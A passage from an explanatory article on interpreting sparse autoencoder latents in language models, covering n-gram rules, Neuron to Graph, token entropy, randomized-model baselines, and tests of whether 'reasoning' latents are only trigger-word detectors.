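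If $p$ is 1 on average, 5 when the latent fires and 2 three tokens later, $R(3)$ is 0.25. Luo and colleagues found that $p$ stays raised after a latent fires, for much longer with some latents than with others. They then built control texts by combining sentences from different documents. Persistence faded faster in the control texts than in natural documents, so part of it depends on the subject of the whole document, not just on neighbouring words. Earlier firings from natural documents also helped to reconstruct later activations, but those from the control texts did not.

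A high $p$ may not explain scattered firing, because it may come from another latent with a similar direction that is firing at that moment. It is more direct to check the latent's own value before the threshold is applied. If that value is raised at all 49 tokens of the security text but only sometimes passes the threshold, the topic label describes the latent better than its firings suggest, and its mean value over the text may be more informative than the exact firing positions. If the value is raised only at the five tokens where the latent fires, neither the topic nor the words at those tokens explain the firing, and the analyst has to look for a trigger earlier in the text.

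## Predicting where a latent fires from the words alone

Precision and recall need a rule to grade, and nobody can write one by hand for each of 24,576 latents. Researchers therefore let a program derive a rule from one set of texts and score its predictions on another. They often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into a single number, F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. For a hypothetical latent that fires on a tenth of all occurrences of "of" and nowhere else, predicting that it fires on every "of" gives a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1. Their ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

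The analyst also has to decide what counts as firing. Some studies count every value above zero, while others count only values above half the maximum. High recall is probably easier to reach with the stricter threshold, since the strongest firings tend to be the most specific. But with that threshold, a rule's match on a token where the latent fires weakly counts as an error.

### Lookup tables

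The simplest predictor is a token lookup table, which amounts to a list of unigrams. To build it, a program runs the model on the training texts and stores the highest value the latent had on each distinct token. In new text, the table predicts the stored value for each token, or zero if the token is not stored. An n-gram lookup table also stores the tokens before each one and predicts firing only when they all match.

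Suppose each word is one token and a latent fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The training texts are "They don't stop", "I can't stop" and "We reached the bus stop". The token table contains "stop", so it wrongly predicts that the latent will fire on every "bus stop" in new text. A table that includes one preceding word contains "don't stop" and "can't stop", so it handles "bus stop" correctly but misses "won't stop". A table with five preceding words would match hardly anything in new text.

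If the token table alone has high precision and recall, the latent is a unigram detector and the analyst doesn't need a more elaborate rule. Such a rule is useful only if it predicts better than both tables. Dooms and Wilhelm also predict which single input tokens will activate a given latent.

### Neuron to Graph, step by step

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) introduced the method behind most later work of this kind. They built it for the language model's own neurons, but it works on anything with a value at each token. The "stop" example uses made-up values to show the steps.

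The program starts with a passage on which the neuron fires strongly, such as "They were tired, but they don't ever stop playing." It finds the token with the highest value, here "stop" with a value of 8, and drops everything after it.

The program then looks for the shortest context that produces at least half of the original value of 8. It gives the model "stop", then "ever stop", then "don't ever stop", and ends the search when the value reaches 4. If the three values are 1, 1.2 and 5, it keeps "don't ever stop".

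Next, it finds out which of the remaining context tokens matter. It replaces each in turn with a padding token, which carries no meaning, and compares the value at "stop" before and after. An earlier and shorter paper, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), *N2G*, gives the importance of token $k$ as

$$I_k = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{masked}}}{a}$$

where $a$ is the original value and $a_{\text{masked}}$ the value with token $k$ replaced. (*Neuron to Graph* prints the fraction upside down.) If replacing "don't" lowers the value from 5 to 1, its importance is 0.8. If replacing "ever" lowers it only to 4.5, its importance is 0.1. With the threshold of 0.75 from *N2G*, "don't" stays in the pattern and "ever" becomes a wildcard.

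The program then looks for similar patterns that the training texts don't contain. DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks, generates replacements for the important context tokens. The program tests each replacement and keeps it if the neuron's activation stays above half its original value. For example, it might keep "can't ever stop", with an activation of 4, and discard "should ever stop", with an activation of 0.5. This step never replaces "stop" itself, so if the neuron also fires on "quit", the program finds that only if a training text contains "quit".

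Finally, the program stores all the patterns in a tree that it reads backwards. The first level holds the tokens on which the neuron fires, the next level holds the tokens before them, and so on. Each complete path ends with the neuron's value for that pattern, divided by the neuron's maximum on the training data. To predict the value at "stop" in "they can't just stop", the program starts at "stop", matches "just" to the wildcard, finds "can't", and returns the stored value. A wildcard matches exactly one token, so "can't stop" needs a separate path. The graphs shown to people omit the wildcards, so they can seem more general than the tree used for prediction.

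### Scores for neurons by layer

Foote and colleagues applied the method to all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model, which took about 48 hours on a single T4 graphics processor. For each neuron, they took the 20 passages with the highest activation, each 1,024 tokens long, built the tree from ten and scored it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing when its value was above half its maximum. Their n-gram lookup table stored five preceding tokens. The methods scored as follows in each layer:

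| Method and measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph, precision | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neuron to Graph, recall | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Neuron to Graph, F1 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Token lookup, precision | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Token lookup, recall | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
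| Token lookup, F1 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| N-gram lookup, precision | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| N-gram lookup, recall | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| N-gram lookup, F1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Each F1 is an average over neurons, so it differs from the F1 computed from the average precision and recall. For Neuron to Graph in layer 0, the latter would be 0.75.

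The token table has high recall in every layer, meaning that most strong firings in the test passages fall on tokens that also made the neuron fire in the training passages. But even in layer 0, the neuron fires on fewer than half of the tokens that the table picks out, and in layer 5 on only a fifth. So the current token usually isn't enough to predict a firing. The context that Neuron to Graph adds helps in every layer, but it helps less in later layers, where Foote and colleagues found that neurons need much longer contexts and respond to more abstract patterns.

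The n-gram table's recall rises from 0.13 to 0.26 in later neurons, even though the patterns get more complex. Foote and colleagues think this is because later neurons tend to need longer and more specific contexts. Another possible explanation is that the top passages of later neurons repeat each other more often.

The precision figures are probably higher than they would be on ordinary text. All the test passages come from the neuron's own top 20, so the test leaves out the other texts, which contain most of the occurrences of "stop" on which the neuron doesn't fire. A plain accuracy score would be even more misleading. In a sample of 50 neurons per layer, *N2G* reports precision and recall of at least 0.99 on tokens where the neuron did not fire, but a program that always predicts "no firing" would do about as well.

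Two neurons show where lists of n-grams fail. One in layer 4 responds to the phrase "category: reptiles", but only if the token "idae", as in "Gekkonidae", appears somewhere before it. Since each wildcard covers one token, the tree needs a separate path for every possible distance between "idae" and the phrase. The other neuron fires on repeated sequences of the form "ab … ab", whatever the tokens are. Foote and colleagues found it by searching for trees in which the same token appears both as context and as the token on which the neuron fires. Its tree can list only the repetitions in the training passages, so it will miss those made of other tokens.

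These scores don't carry over to latents, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One neuron's tree has three separate parts, for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on "a fun, over the top". Foote and colleagues chose a model whose design reduces this mixing, and they expect lower scores in typical models. An SAE is supposed to separate these patterns into different latents, so each latent might need a shorter list.

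### "Don't stop" and the problem with recall

Gao and colleagues used a modified version of Neuron to Graph on latents because it let them measure precision with little compute. They were worried about scores that depend mostly on recall, like the one on which "stop" scored highly as an explanation for the "don't stop" unit.

A common kind of test compares passages on which the latent fires with random ones. Suppose the analyst collects 20 of each and checks whether they contain "stop". All 20 firing passages do, and the random ones probably don't, because the word is fairly rare, so the rule probably gets all 40 right. But in the hypothetical example from the beginning, the latent fires on only 20 of 100 occurrences of "stop", so the same rule is wrong on four out of five of them.

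As SAEs grow and their latents become more specific, a random sample contains even fewer near misses, so the analyst has to search for errors deliberately. To test an n-gram rule, the analyst can use a text search to find every match in a new collection, then run the model only on those passages.

### N-gram rules for latents

To build a rule for a latent, Gao and colleagues randomly sampled up to 16 of its firings, not just the strongest. For each, they found the shortest run of tokens ending at that point that still gave at least half the original activation. They then replaced each token with padding to see if it could become a wildcard. They also added a padding token at the front to check whether the latent depends on absolute position, for example by firing only on the third token of a text. They describe no step for substituting similar words. They measured recall on another 16 firings.

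In the paper, one latent's rule has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. The latent almost always fires where the rule matches, but nearly half of its firings happen elsewhere. Another latent's rule has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, so that rule is nearly useless.

Low recall is weak evidence against the rule claim, since the program uses so few firings. For the latent that fires on 200 equally common years, 16 firings cover at most 16 years, so the rule has a recall of at most 0.08 and a precision of 1, even though a list of 200 unigrams would describe the latent perfectly. Recall estimated from 16 firings is also noisy, with a standard error of about 0.12 for a value of 0.56. Low precision is more informative, because it means the listed n-grams often occur without a firing, though longer contexts might still raise the precision.

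On average, rules did better for SAEs with more latents in total and fewer active per token. This fits the idea that a wide, sparse SAE divides the same activations into narrower patterns. At the same width and a similar number of active latents, rules for TopK SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of rules for ReLU SAEs and only slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues see this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious firings. In GPT-2 small, earlier layers were easier to describe with token patterns, as is also true of neurons, while later layers were better at recovering known concepts.

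One exception to the trend was an SAE with 2,048 latents, of which 512 are active at each token, which also got good scores. Its average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens, so a rule that matches every token has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25. With 32 active latents out of 32,768, the same rule would have a precision of about 0.001. The firing rate is therefore the chance level for precision, and analysts should report it next to the score.

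Gao and colleagues also tested all the rules of an SAE together. They predicted every latent's value from its rule, passed the predicted values through the decoder, put the result back into GPT-2 small and measured how well the model still predicted text. Before decoding, they multiplied each predicted value $s$ by

$$c = \frac{E[sa]}{E[s^2]}$$

where $a$ is the latent's true value and $E$ an average over tokens. This factor minimizes the squared error between $cs$ and $a$. The rules captured more of GPT-2 small than bigrams alone do, and wider and sparser SAEs gave better predictions.

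If the strong version of the hypothesis were true, a complete set of rules would do as well here as the latents. But a gap wouldn't refute it, because better rules might exist, and Gao and colleagues say their method captures only very simple patterns. Their results are averages over latents, so they also can't settle the rule claim, which is about the share of latents with high precision and high recall.

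### Rules in 2025 and 2026

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published precision and recall for plain n-gram rules on the latents of a current model. The closest studies use richer rules, older models or a language model as the judge.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, returned to GPT-2 small and trained SAEs on the outputs of single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. Their basic rule is a skip-gram, two items in a fixed order with any distance between them. For example, one latent in the first layer fires on "then" when "If" appears earlier in the text. Skip-gram rules solve the problem that the "idae" neuron poses for Neuron to Graph.

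They found that around 100 skip-grams describe a majority of the latents well, far more than the ten n-grams in the example claim above. They also found that later layers fit worse and need more rules. The items in a skip-gram correspond to tokens only in the first layer. In later layers, each item is a latent from the layer's input, so under the rule one latent fires when two others have fired, and those two may respond to anything.

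Friedman and colleagues' scores also depend on how they sampled the text. For each latent, they used the 100 passages where it fired most strongly and 100 random passages where it didn't fire. Suppose a rule matches 90 of the first 100 and 5 of the random ones. Its precision is 90/95, or 0.95. In ordinary text, a latent that fires on one token in 375 would fire 100 times in 37,500 tokens. The rule would still match 90 of those firings, but it would also match 5 percent of the other 37,400 tokens, or 1,870, so its precision would be only 0.05. They also assign a precision of 1 to any rule that makes no predictions, which raises the average further when there are few rules.

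Predicting some latents requires checking that certain words are absent. One latent fires at the end of web addresses, and the skip-gram "://" followed by "com" describes it fairly well, but its value drops if "twitter" appears in the text. The paper's estimates of the share of latents with such exceptions range from over a quarter to a majority. Another latent tends to fire more strongly if "games" occurs several times. A list of n-grams can't express either pattern compactly, and someone reading the passages where the first latent fires most strongly would probably miss the "twitter" exception, because nothing suppressed the latent there.

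*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes latents in GPT-2 small and the newer Gemma-2-2B, using a notation modelled on the patterns programmers use to search text. A "symbol" stands for an exact string, a "lexeme" for all forms of a word, and a "field" for a category such as colours. A "context" limits a pattern to one subject. A description made only of symbols and lexemes is close to an n-gram rule, but a field is a concept, and someone would have to list its members to turn it into such a rule.

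A language model wrote these descriptions for 1,000 latents per layer. Descriptions in early layers more often had a single element, while those in later layers were longer and used more fields. A language model also did the scoring, so the scores don't measure how well an exact text search would perform. When the language model was given different examples of the same latent, it wrote an identical description only 33.6 percent of the time, which was still more often than with plain English.

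In a small study with 24 people, one latent behaved much like an n-gram detector. It fires on variants of "expected to", and its plain-English description presented the phrase as indicating anticipation, so one participant thought the latent would not fire on a sentence about someone who doesn't know what "expected to" means. It fired strongly on that sentence, so the description that simply named the words was the better guide to where it fires.

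Wang and colleagues had a language model judge a sample of 1,000 latents from Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, and 17.2 percent passed as concepts. The judge's instructions include a separate grade for latents that follow one surface rule, such as an exact token, a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern. The rule has to explain at least eight of ten strong firings. This grade is about as close as a judge can get to testing the rule claim from reading examples, but it measures only how many firings the rule covers. A latent for "don't stop" could therefore pass as a detector for "stop", even if it doesn't fire on other uses of the word.

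### Token entropy

The entropy measure from the example of the latent for years needs no rule at all. If $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, the token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Suppose a latent's values add up to 6 on "delve", 1 on "explore" and 1 on "examine". The shares of the total are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and their entropy is about 1.06 bits. Raising 2 to this power gives 2.1, the effective number of tokens. A latent that fires only on "delve" has an effective number of 1.

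Gao and colleagues calculated a similar effective number from squared activations and found that an SAE's latents fall roughly into two groups. The effective number is always below 100 in the smaller group, which contains about a quarter of the latents, and sometimes reaches 1,000 in the larger one. If a latent fires evenly across 100 tokens, ten n-grams that don't end in a wildcard cover at most a tenth of its firings.

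High entropy is therefore evidence against a short rule, but low entropy isn't evidence for one, because entropy leaves out the occurrences on which the latent doesn't fire. A latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't" has an entropy of 0, and so does one that fires on "stop" only in sarcastic sentences. Entropy also depends on the sample, as the rules from 16 firings do, because 16 firings of equal strength can't give more than 4 bits.

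Very few latents pass a strict test for firing on a single word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 3.9 million latents from six models, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. To pass, a latent needed at least 60 percent of its 20 strongest activations to be on variants of one complete word, and its second-highest value could be at most 70 percent of its highest. In GPT-2 small, 364 latents passed, 91 percent of them in layer 0. That is 0.12 percent of all 294,912 latents. Cho and colleagues report 1.48 percent because they divide by the number of latents in one layer.

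The low count of 364 depends on the criteria, so it doesn't mean that word detectors are rare. Without the requirement of a complete word, the count rises to 4,227. Taken literally, the condition on the two highest values also excludes a perfect detector for "delve" that fires equally strongly on every occurrence, because the two values are then equal.

### Trained and random transformers

Entropy turned out to be more useful than explanation scores for comparing trained models with random ones. The study by Heap and colleagues that found word detectors in randomized models used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The SAEs had 64 latents for each number in the residual stream and kept the 32 largest. Each SAE trained on the activations of one of five versions of a model:

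| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Randomized with embeddings | All weights, with the mean and variance of each trained table preserved |
| Randomized without embeddings | The same, except the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Control | The input vectors: each occurrence of a token gets new random numbers, while the weights stay trained |

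The control removes the link between a word and its vector. In the other four versions, every "delve" enters the model as the same vector, even if that vector is random.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, based on the latent's strongest firings. It then received passages with some tokens marked and predicted, from the explanation alone, whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. The score is the AUC of these predictions, so 0.5 is chance.

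The control scored near chance, as expected. The randomized versions scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, and for the largest model their curves overlapped the trained model's. Other common measures, such as how well the SAE rebuilds the activations, showed a broadly similar pattern. The results held when Heap and colleagues trained some SAEs on ten times as much text, and when they changed the number of latents or how many are active.

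It may seem strange that a random network has latents that people can explain. Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from the text. Suppose that an input vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse code, for example with one entry per word, and $D$ is a table of directions. Multiplying by any table of weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The sparse code stays the same even though the directions change, so an SAE can still find it. A real transformer also has attention and nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues found signs, in experiments with small artificial networks, that random layers preserve sparse structure and may add to it. They leave open which of these two effects matters more in transformers.

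The latents from the randomized models seem to fire on particular tokens. One in layer 20 fires on "Stark", whether in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" or "Tony Stark". Its automatic explanation is that it responds to people or entities with authority over something. Another fires on "small", and its explanation mentions adjectives that describe size. Both explanations describe a concept when the latent fires on a specific word, which is a good reason to check the tokens before trusting a label.

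Token entropy separates the versions much better. In the trained models it rises from layer to layer, so the latents become less tied to single tokens. In the randomized models it is generally lower and doesn't show this rise. In the control it is high throughout, because the latents fire on many tokens in no pattern that the explanations capture.

High entropy alone is therefore not a sign of abstraction. Heap and colleagues also compared each latent's entropy with its explanation score in the largest model. In the randomized versions, latents that fire on a wider range of tokens tend to have worse explanations. This tendency is weaker in the trained model, where some latents fire on many different tokens but still match their explanations well. These are the best candidates for latents that respond to more than words, though a latent that responds to a long list of related words would look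 the same in this test.

### What the comparison says about the statistics claim

SAEs on randomized models can reach explanation scores similar to those on trained models, so a high score can't rule out that latents reflect the training text rather than the model's computation. But the entropy results count against the stronger claim that the text and architecture alone determine the latents. The trained and randomized models share both, yet entropy behaves differently in them, so training clearly changes what the latents in later layers respond to. The comparison is less informative about word detectors, because they appear in both kinds of model.

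Heap and colleagues report a contrary result from Bricken and colleagues, who found in 2023 that explanation scores distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones. The two findings may be compatible, because the randomized versions of Heap and colleagues' smallest models also had relatively low scores, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They point out that useful chess concepts, unlike many words, don't have to be rare, so a random network may have less ready-made sparse structure to pass on. All of their own results come from one family of models and one collection of text.

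Deleting latents from a running model is a more direct test. Cho and colleagues deleted latents tied to single tokens, which they chose for this experiment by comparing each latent's direction with the model's input vectors. Deleting such a latent significantly lowered the model's score for its token in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. With one family of SAEs for Llama, however, the token's rank among the predictions nearly always returned to within a factor of two of its earlier rank, so other parts of the model seem to compensate.

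This is evidence that trained models use some of their word detectors, although part of the effect may be automatic. GPT-2 uses the same table for its input vectors and its predictions, so removing a direction that resembles the vector for "delve" should lower the score for "delve" almost by definition. A good baseline would be an SAE with partly random weights on the trained model, like those Korznikov and colleagues used to check other edits. A randomized model wouldn't work as a baseline because its predictions are very poor with or without the latent.

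## Inserting trigger words and rewriting the text

Deleting a latent shows what it contributes to the model's output. To find out what makes it fire, an analyst can change the text instead. If a word is sufficient, inserting it into unrelated text should make the latent fire, and if the word is necessary, the latent should stop firing when the text is paraphrased without it.

Correlations can't replace these checks, because words and concepts usually occur together. Backtracking and the word "wait" are an example. Suppose that 1,000 passages divide as follows:

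| Passage | Number | Does a detector for "wait" fire? | Does a latent for backtracking fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking with "wait" | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| Backtracking without "wait" | 5 | No | Yes |
| "Wait" without backtracking | 5 | Yes | No |
| Neither | 945 | No | No |

In these passages, the word "wait" predicts when the backtracking latent activates with a precision and recall of 0.9, even though the latent doesn't respond to the word itself. A latent that does respond to the word would differ from it on only ten passages. The analyst can produce as many such passages as the test needs by inserting "wait" into ordinary text and by paraphrasing passages that contain "wait" to remove it.

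Ma and colleagues, who set the three conditions for a genuine reasoning latent, made both kinds of change.

### Choosing the candidates

The researchers began with latents that seem to respond to reasoning. They took one set of reasoning texts from 1,000 hard mathematics problems with solutions by language models, and another from questions about science, logic puzzles and everyday decisions. They took ordinary texts from the Pile, a large collection of English writing. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source and cut each text to 64 tokens.

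For each latent, they took the maximum over each text and compared the averages with Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups, so a $d$ of 1 means their averages are one standard deviation apart. The 100 latents with the highest $d$ became the candidates, provided they also passed a significance test and had an AUC of at least 0.6.

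The study repeats this in 22 settings. The 14 main ones pair each of two sets of reasoning texts with each of seven layers: three from Gemma-3-12B, three from Gemma-3-4B, and one from a version of DeepSeek-R1. Six more use older Gemma models and Llama 3.1, and the last two use other measures to rank the latents.

In a setting that ranked the candidates by AUC, their average AUC for separating the texts was only 0.667, where 0.5 is chance. The texts also differ in more than reasoning. Language models wrote the solutions, while the Pile is mostly human writing on other subjects, so the method can pick latents that respond to mathematical notation or to a machine's formal style. The first 64 tokens of a solution also probably contain more statements of a plan than corrections of a mistake.

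The choice of reasoning texts had a large effect on which features became candidates. For the same Gemma 3 model and layer, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates found with mathematics texts were also found with the general questions. We would expect more overlap if most candidates responded to reasoning itself.

### Finding and inserting the trigger words

To find a candidate's trigger words, Ma and colleagues ranked the tokens that occurred at least five times in the reasoning texts by the candidate's average value over all occurrences of each token. They ranked bigrams and trigrams the same way, requiring at least three occurrences for bigrams and two for trigrams.

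They then inserted the triggers into ordinary texts in eight ways. In some, they put three of the top ten tokens at the beginning, scattered them through the text, or replaced random words with them. In others, they inserted two bigrams, one trigram, or a token with words that often precede it. If the triggers are "wait", "but" and "let", the simplest method is to put those three words in front of a passage about, say, gardening. Three tokens make up less than 5 percent of a 64-token text.

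For each method, they computed Cohen's $d$ between 500 altered and 500 unaltered texts. The method with the highest $d$ decided the latent's class. The table gives the classes for the mathematics texts at layer 22 of two models:

| Model | Token-driven ($d$ of 0.8 or more) | Partially token-driven (0.5 to 0.8) | Weakly token-driven (0.2 to 0.5) | Context-dependent (below 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
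| Gemma-3-4B | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |

These two rows show the lowest and highest response rates among the main settings, where 45 to 90 percent of the candidates responded to insertion. With the other eight settings included, the range is 43 to 96 percent.

The percentages combine strong and weak responses. In Gemma-2-2B, 56 of the 100 mathematics candidates responded, but only two were token-driven and 36 were weakly token-driven. Most of the candidates were far from simple word detectors.

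### How much a large effect means

A "large" effect is still a long way from a reliable rule. Suppose that a latent is zero in all unaltered texts and has the value 1 in a share $q$ of the altered ones. The pooled variance is then $q(1-q)/2$, which gives

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2q}{1-q}}$$

The latent counts as token-driven if it fires in about 24 percent of the altered texts, which gives a $d$ of 0.8. It counts as weakly token-driven if it fires in 2 percent. A good n-gram rule would require a latent to fire in 90 percent, which gives a $d$ of 4.2. The average $d$ over the candidates in each main setting was between 0.5 and 1.5.

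The measure can also understate how well a feature detects a word. If 95 percent of ordinary texts already contain a comma, a perfect comma detector fires on most texts before the insertion, so adding a comma to every text gives a $d$ of only 0.32.

Choosing the best of eight methods adds few false positives. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero. Fewer than one unrelated latent in 100 should reach 0.2 with any of the eight methods. But this choice also means that a latent counts as token-driven even if it responds to its triggers with only one of the eight methods.

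Almost any inserted token might have an effect, and this is harder to rule out. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, placing tokens at the beginning worked best for about 70 percent of the latents. Three unrelated words at the start make a text odd, which can change the vectors at all later positions. Ma and colleagues don't describe a control with random tokens, so it is unclear how much of the response depends on the chosen words. The maximum activation over the text also doesn't show whether the latent fired on the inserted word or somewhere after it.

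Anyone who repeats the test should therefore insert equally rare random tokens in the same places and record where the latent fires. Comparing each text with its own altered version would also help, because the latent's value varies so much between texts.

Ma and colleagues report that inserting trigger words brought the candidates at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B up to their level on real reasoning text. The averages support this, at 417 for ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 for reasoning text, but the medians were 26, 69 and 144. A few latents with very large values dominate the averages, so the typical candidate probably stayed well below its level on reasoning text.

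### Concentration on a few tokens

A simpler measure, which doesn't require changing any text, is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on the 30 tokens with the highest average values. Ma and colleagues found that in Gemma-3-4B this share was lower in middle layers than in early or late ones, as we would expect if middle layers depend least on individual words. They therefore took their candidates from middle and later layers.

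Set beside the results of insertion, the candidates' average concentration looks like this:

| Model and layer | Concentration, mathematics | Responded, mathematics | Concentration, general questions | Responded, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 17 | 0.53 | 79% | 0.64 | 83% |
| Gemma-3-12B, 22 | 0.46 | 45% | 0.62 | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B, 27 | 0.52 | 75% | 0.71 | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 17 | 0.40 | 90% | 0.64 | 79% |
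| Gemma-3-4B, 22 | 0.54 | 90% | 0.69 | 78% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 27 | 0.53 | 89% | 0.67 | 72% |

Concentration and response to insertion often give different results. The candidates with the lowest concentration (0.40) responded to insertion as often as any others, while those with the highest (0.71) responded less often than most. Like token entropy, concentration can be high for a latent that also needs context, so inserting a word may not activate it. It can also be low for a latent that responds to every word on a long list.

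### Counterexamples written by a language model

The context-dependent candidates could still respond to longer phrases. For these, Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. In each setting, it examined up to 20 latents in four steps:

1. It received the latent's top tokens and some reasoning texts with the latent's value at each token, and proposed what the latent detects.
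2. It wrote five texts that contain the proposed pattern but no reasoning. A text counted as a false positive if the latent exceeded half of its highest value on the original reasoning texts.
3. It paraphrased five reasoning texts that had strongly activated the latent. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the latent stayed below 5 percent of that highest value.
4. It repeated this for up to ten rounds, or until it had three counterexamples of each kind, and then classified the latent.

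Gemini analyzed 248 latents from the main settings and classified none as a genuine reasoning latent, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also classified none of the 126 latents it analyzed from the other settings as genuine.

One of these latents, from layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, fires in a solution that begins by counting a girl's marbles. Gemini's explanation was that the latent detects "First, I need to" and fires on "I". The latent fired just as strongly on "First, I need to wipe the table", but barely fired when the solution was paraphrased to begin "Start by noting the 7 marbles". It therefore seems to respond more to the phrase than to the arithmetic.

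However, this explanation can't be exactly right, because the model has not yet read "need to" when it reaches "I". The latent can depend only on "First, I" and whatever came before it. That trigger is short enough for the trigram insertion to cover, but the insertion did not activate the latent. The program may have picked other trigrams, or put this one in the middle of a sentence. Either way, the "context-dependent" category included a latent that looks very much like an n-gram detector.

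### What the rejections mean for the n-gram hypothesis

The paper prints all 20 of Gemini's explanations for that setting, and only two describe an n-gram or phrase detector. According to Gemini, another latent fires on "to" when it expresses a purpose or a necessity, in both recipes and mathematics. One responds to abstract nouns such as "process", "problem" and "topic", and several respond to a speaker announcing the next steps. Such a latent doesn't qualify as a reasoning latent, but a short list of n-grams may not predict when it fires either. If a latent fires on hundreds of ways to announce a plan, it may represent the act of announcing a plan.

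The counterexamples can't settle this, because many of them contain several trigger words. One text about a water supply uses "effectively", "first", "comprehensively", "next", "thoroughly" and "accurately" within a few sentences. The latent's response doesn't show which of these words are necessary to activate it, or whether the combination is. To derive a rule, the analyst would have to remove them one at a time, as Neuron to Graph does.

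Some counterexamples also depend on a narrow idea of reasoning. In one supposedly non-reasoning text, a speaker looks for pre-drilled holes to determine which board is the bottom of a bookshelf, which most people would call a simple inference. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning in the original text. One begins "Current trends in technology highlight Generative AI" and reads like an encyclopedia entry, whereas in the original, the speaker was working out how to answer a question. A latent that represents planning an answer should therefore not activate on the paraphrase.

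The search is also very demanding, because Gemini can try 50 texts of each kind over ten rounds. If a latent wrongly fired on one in ten of the texts designed to fool it, 50 attempts would yield at least three false positives about 89 percent of the time. But in the paper's figures for 153 latents, three quarters of the searches ended within two rounds, or ten attempts of each kind. Most of these latents were therefore easy to fool, so the large number of attempts allowed can't be the main reason they were rejected.

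If we trust Gemini's judgments, finding no genuine candidates among 248 suggests, with 95 percent confidence, that at most about 1.2 percent of the candidates this selection method would find are genuine. For the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 are only 0.6 percent of the SAE's 16,384 latents, and the method favours latents for words that are common in reasoning texts. We therefore can't generalize to all latents from either the 45 to 90 percent that responded to insertion or the complete failure of the rest.

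Ma and colleagues add that the model may spread reasoning over many latents, with none tracking it alone. They also amplified three candidate latents inside Gemma-3-12B to see if its answers improved. On 30 competition problems, accuracy fell from 26.7 percent to 20 percent with one latent and 10 percent with another, and stayed the same with the third. They treat this as a side result. A latent that only detects "wait" could change the model's answers by making it write "wait" more often.

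### Why a penalty on firing may favour cues

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect latents for cue words. In their simplified model, the activation for a reasoning text is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, spread evenly over $k-1$ directions at right angles to $v_1$ and to each other, and its squared length is 1 on average.

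The decoder already has the right $k$ directions in its table $W$, so the code $z$ could rebuild $h$ perfectly. But the code has to minimize

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Because the directions are orthogonal, we can solve for each coordinate of $z$ separately. The solution moves each coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue therefore keeps the value $a - \lambda/2$ if $a > \lambda/2$. The varied part is divided among $k-1$ coordinates with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so as $k$ grows, these coordinates get smaller and more of them fall below $\lambda/2$.

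The theorem limits how much of the varied part survives. On average, the sum of its squared code entries, which the paper calls recovered energy, satisfies

$$E\big[\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert_2^2\big] \le b^2\, \frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. With a penalty ratio $\lambda/b$ of 0.5 and 16 directions, $u$ is 1 and the bound is about 48 percent of $b^2$. With 100 directions, $u$ is 2.5 and the bound is about 1.4 percent.

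The proof also contains an exact formula, in which $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

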